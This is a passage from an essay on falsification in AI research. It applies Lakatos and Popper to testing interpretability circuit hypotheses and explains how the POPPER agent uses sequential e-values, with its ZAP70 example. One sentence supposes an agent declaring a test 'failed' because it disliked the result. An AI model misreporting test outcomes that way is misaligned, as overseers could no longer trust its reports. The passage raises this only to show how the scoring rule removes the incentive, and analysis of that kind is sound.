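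A repair in Lakatos's preferred style would identify the assumption that failed. The circuit hypothesis assumes that nothing outside the circuit helps the model choose between the names. The earlier suggestion that the model gets information about gender from outside the circuit would be such a repair. The ten worst cases prompted this repair, so they cannot test it, but the two repairs make different predictions about new cases. In the table, the right answer is always a woman's name, so the gender repair predicts that the circuit will fail whenever the corrupted sentence contains only men's names.

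| New test | If romantic objects are the problem | If gender is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Kiss, only men in the corrupted sentence | The circuit fails | The circuit fails |
| Kiss, only women in the corrupted sentence | The circuit fails | The circuit works |
| Drink, only men in the corrupted sentence | The circuit works | The circuit fails |
| Drink, only women in the corrupted sentence | The circuit works | The circuit works |

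The second and third rows would distinguish the two. The gender repair also predicts that restoring the original signal from some component outside the circuit will correct the answer. Researchers who searched for that component would learn something about the mechanism if they found it, and would have a counterexample to the repair if they didn't.

Popper's test for an ad hoc repair was similar. He objected to hypotheses that are introduced to remove a particular difficulty and cannot be tested independently. Worrall points out that building a hypothesis to remove a difficulty is not wrong in itself, since astronomers proposed Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus. That repair was independently testable because astronomers could use it to work out where to look.

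Revision made the label worse for another of InterpAgent's features. The first refined label concerned terms from pharmacology and geometry, with a focus on compound or hyphenated words, and had a d of 8.54. The second added that the terms occasionally display Spanish word forms, and its d was 1.22. Because of the word "occasionally", a text can fit the label with or without Spanish word forms, so the addition excludes nothing. None of the later labels ranked above the first refined one. InterpAgent eventually recognised the problem and reported that the feature seemed to respond to more than one concept.

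### POPPER and valid stopping

Statisticians have a method that lets an agent choose each test in light of earlier results, and stop at any point, while still controlling its error rate. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds this method into an agent called POPPER, which tests hypotheses in biology and the social sciences. One such hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER starts from the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate it. It looks for a consequence of the null hypothesis, such as that ZAP70's activity is unrelated to the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. It then tests this consequence on data and obtains a p-value.

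POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is, in the worst case, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the e-value κp^(κ−1) then averages exactly 1. Small p-values give large e-values. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α. Here α is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so an α of 0.1 requires a product of at least 10.

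The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all of it on every round. If the null hypothesis is true, no round favours the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, no matter when the gambler stops. With ordinary p-values, choosing when to stop based on the results can raise the error rate. An agent that ran up to five independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would reject a true null hypothesis 23% of the time.

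Huang and colleagues report these results for ZAP70. The e-values in the table follow from the reported totals.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity go with that of pathway genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter the gene's activity affect the pathway? | Test failed to run | 0.5 (implied) | Not given |
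| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

A p-value of 1 gives e = κ, so the first row shows that κ is 0.5. The e-values of the three completed tests multiply to about 61.5, but the last total is half that, so the calculation must have counted the failed test as an e-value of 0.5. The paper's text and algorithm instead record a failed test but leave it out of the product. Both totals exceed 10, so the verdict is the same. Counting the failure as 0.5 is safer. An agent might declare a test a failure because it disliked the result, but under this rule it would gain nothing by doing so, because no p-value can produce an e-value below 0.5.

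The guarantee depends on three conditions. Each consequence that POPPER tests must follow from the null hypothesis. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen, so the agent chooses data sets from a description of their contents and does not reuse data. And the decision to stop must depend only on results so far. When Huang and colleagues shuffled data to make the null hypothesis true, POPPER rejected it 8% to 10% of the time. Without its check of the first condition, the rate rose to 30% or more on two of the three benchmarks.

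### Why the guarantee does not cover silence

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is the denial of the hypothesis under investigation. The null hypothesis is therefore the claim that survives or falls in the tests, although Huang and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that a hypothesis becomes more trustworthy if it survives them. The hypothesis that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 gained support because two tests gave results that would be expected if it were true and not if it were false.

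When the total stays below 10, POPPER has failed to reject the null hypothesis, which does not support the hypothesis being tested. Jin's (2025) lecture slides, *POPPER*, label this outcome "insufficient evidence", but it also counts slightly against the hypothesis. On the interleukin-2 benchmark, POPPER rejected 58% of false null hypotheses and 8% of true ones, so a failure to reject favours the null hypothesis by 0.92/0.42, a Bayes factor of about 2.2. In a search for counterexamples, however, finding none favours the hypothesis, so an agent that used POPPER's error rate to support its own failed search would have the inference backwards.

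Failed predictions also lower POPPER's total very little. The first ZAP70 test found no sign of the binding one might expect, which only halved the total. Four such failures followed by a single p-value of one in a million would give 0.5^4 × 500, or about 31, enough to reject the null hypothesis. This is reasonable if one real effect is enough to refute the claim that a gene does nothing. But a mechanistic hypothesis combines several claims, and four failed predictions could refute it however strongly the fifth was confirmed.

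POPPER's first condition would also be hard to meet if the method were applied directly to a circuit. If "these heads copy the name" is false, disabling the heads could still change the output, because they might affect it in some other way. An agent that disabled the heads, saw a large effect and rejected the null hypothesis would have shown only that the heads affect the output.

E-values can still support a claim about how rarely a hypothesis fails. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the mechanistic hypothesis fails on at least 10% of some distribution of inputs. The experimenter starts with a total of 1, multiplies it by 1/0.9 for each random input on which the mechanistic hypothesis predicts correctly, and sets it to 0 at the first failure. If the true failure rate is 10% or more, the average multiplier is at most 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 1, so the total is a valid e-value. After 29 correct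 predictions in a row, the total passes 20 and the experimenter can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

This method can also allow for repairs. The total starts again at 1 for each new version, which is tested on fresh inputs. If the agent may try up to five versions, the experimenter can require a total of 100 instead of 20, which takes 44 correct predictions in a row. The chance of accepting any version that fails at least 10% of the time is then still at most 5%. This guarantee holds because random sampling sets the probability of meeting a failure. When an agent chooses its own test cases, someone has to measure that probability.
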